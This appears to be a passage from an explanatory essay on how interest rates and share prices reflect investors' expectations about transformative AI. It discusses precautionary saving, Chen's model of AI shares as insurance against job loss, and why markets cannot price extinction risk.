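The explanation I find most plausible is that AI makes savers' own futures more uncertain. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI doubles their consumption over ten years and a 20% chance that it halves it. On average their consumption rises by 70%, or 5.4% a year. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much after the doubling and four times as much after the halving, so its expected value is

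$$0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.2 \times 4 = 1$$

That is exactly what an extra dollar is worth today, so the real rate this person requires is just their impatience of 1%, as if they expected no growth. If growth of 5.4% were certain, they would require nearly 12%. The risk of loss makes them save more, which economists call precautionary saving. The required rate is the same whether the whole economy might shrink or the economy is sure to grow but a fifth of its people will lose and nobody knows which.

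If most people already know they won't share in the gains, the interest rate they demand on savings depends on how fast they expect their own consumption to grow. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher but total labour income hardly changes, so savers who live on wages would have no reason to demand a higher rate. The owners of AI companies would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would push rates up. But lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, so the rate depends mostly on the people keenest to save.

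In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, explosive growth comes with low bond yields. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the riskless interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20.

Andrews and Farboodi calculate that uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields, but their simple model treats the whole country as one household, so it can't capture the fear of being among the losers. PIMCO, a large bond investor, also thinks AI may lower interest rates through precautionary saving and better government finances, even if it raises growth in the long run. PIMCO earns money by managing bonds, and falling rates would raise the value of the bonds its clients already hold.

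In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their developer can run or license, and rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits the idea that investors care who receives the gains, since open models should spread them more widely. But the finding is based on even fewer releases of each kind, so it could easily be due to chance.

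### Why expensive AI shares need not mean optimism

High share prices seem like clearer evidence that investors expect a boom. But faster growth has two opposite effects on shares, because it raises both future dividends and the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the price of the whole stock market relative to this year's dividends is

$$\frac{1}{r-g} = \frac{1}{\rho + h + (\gamma-1)\,g}$$

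With log utility, impatience of 1% and no hazard, this is 100 whatever the growth rate. With a risk aversion of 2, it falls from 33 at 2% growth to about 6 at 15% growth. Chow and colleagues report that the economist John Cochrane considers this the realistic case, so that news of an AI boom would lower share prices on average. (They state the condition for this the wrong way round, but the numerical example in their paper has it right.)

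Shares in AI companies could still do well if the companies' profits grew faster than the economy. But the company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly listed, a government might take over the profits, and extinction would make every share worthless.

Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that AI shares may also be expensive because people buy them as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. If AI does take someone's job, AI companies will probably be making large profits, so their shares pay off when the owner needs money most. People will therefore pay more for these shares than their average dividends would justify.

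In the model, a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity, has a small chance of happening each year. When it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but ordinary households' share halves, so they consume 25% less. The dividends of AI companies rise 3.2-fold and those of other companies only 1.2-fold. Risk aversion is 4, so an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to households after the singularity as before. They can't buy stakes in private AI companies, which would protect them better.

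The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends. The last two rows are Chen's results, and the first two follow from the same equations.

| Assumption | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of a singularity | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% chance a year, and households consume 50% more afterwards | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| 1% chance a year, and households consume 25% less afterwards | 26.5 | 13.3 |
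| The same, but a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

AI shares cost almost three times as much in the third row as in the second, although the technology and the dividends are the same. If households share fully in the boom, the chance of a singularity makes AI shares slightly cheaper, because the extra dividends would arrive when households were already rich. A high price for AI shares can therefore mean that buyers are afraid of AI.

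AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that one of its results, about when households would try to block AI, is wrong as stated. The share prices don't depend on that result.

It is less clear that many real investors think this way. The people most likely to lose their wages own few shares, so they can't be buying much of this insurance. Andrews and Farboodi also found that neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chip maker Nvidia moved unusually around the release of new models, apart from brief periods well before it. News of faster progress should have raised the price of AI shares whether people bought them as insurance or because they were optimistic about AI profits, so this evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

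### Why markets can hardly price extinction

An investor who fears a crash can buy something that pays out in one, such as government bonds or an option to sell shares at today's price. Nobody would be alive to collect a payout after extinction, so nobody has a reason to trade a claim that pays out then, and we can't use its price to infer what people think the risk is.

Comparing asset prices doesn't tell us much about extinction risk either. As Andrews and Farboodi point out, if two assets pay out on the same date, a chance of extinction before that date lowers both prices by the same proportion. In the last two rows of the table, extinction risk narrows the gap between AI shares and other shares, but lower expected AI profits would also narrow it.

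That leaves the general level of interest rates, where a smaller disaster can hide the risk of extinction. People who expect to survive a crash save more for it, which lowers the riskless rate. In the earlier crash example, there was a 3% chance each year of losing 30% of consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, this lowers the rate by

$$0.03 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.7^{2}} - 1\right)$$

or about 3.1 points. A 3% extinction hazard raises it by 3 points. Investors who feared both would accept almost the same interest rate as investors who feared neither.

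Someone who thinks the market is wrong also can't easily correct it. If the yield on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%. An investor who expects extinction could therefore borrow such bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. This makes money only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the profit. That might take years, and the investor has to pay to keep the bet open while waiting. A bet on explosive growth has a milder version of the same problem, as in the wager with Moll.

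The alternative is to save less and spend more now. That is sensible for someone who expects either outcome, but one person's spending doesn't affect world interest rates. Tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before yields moved noticeably, and most of them don't follow AI closely enough to have a view on what will happen in thirty years.
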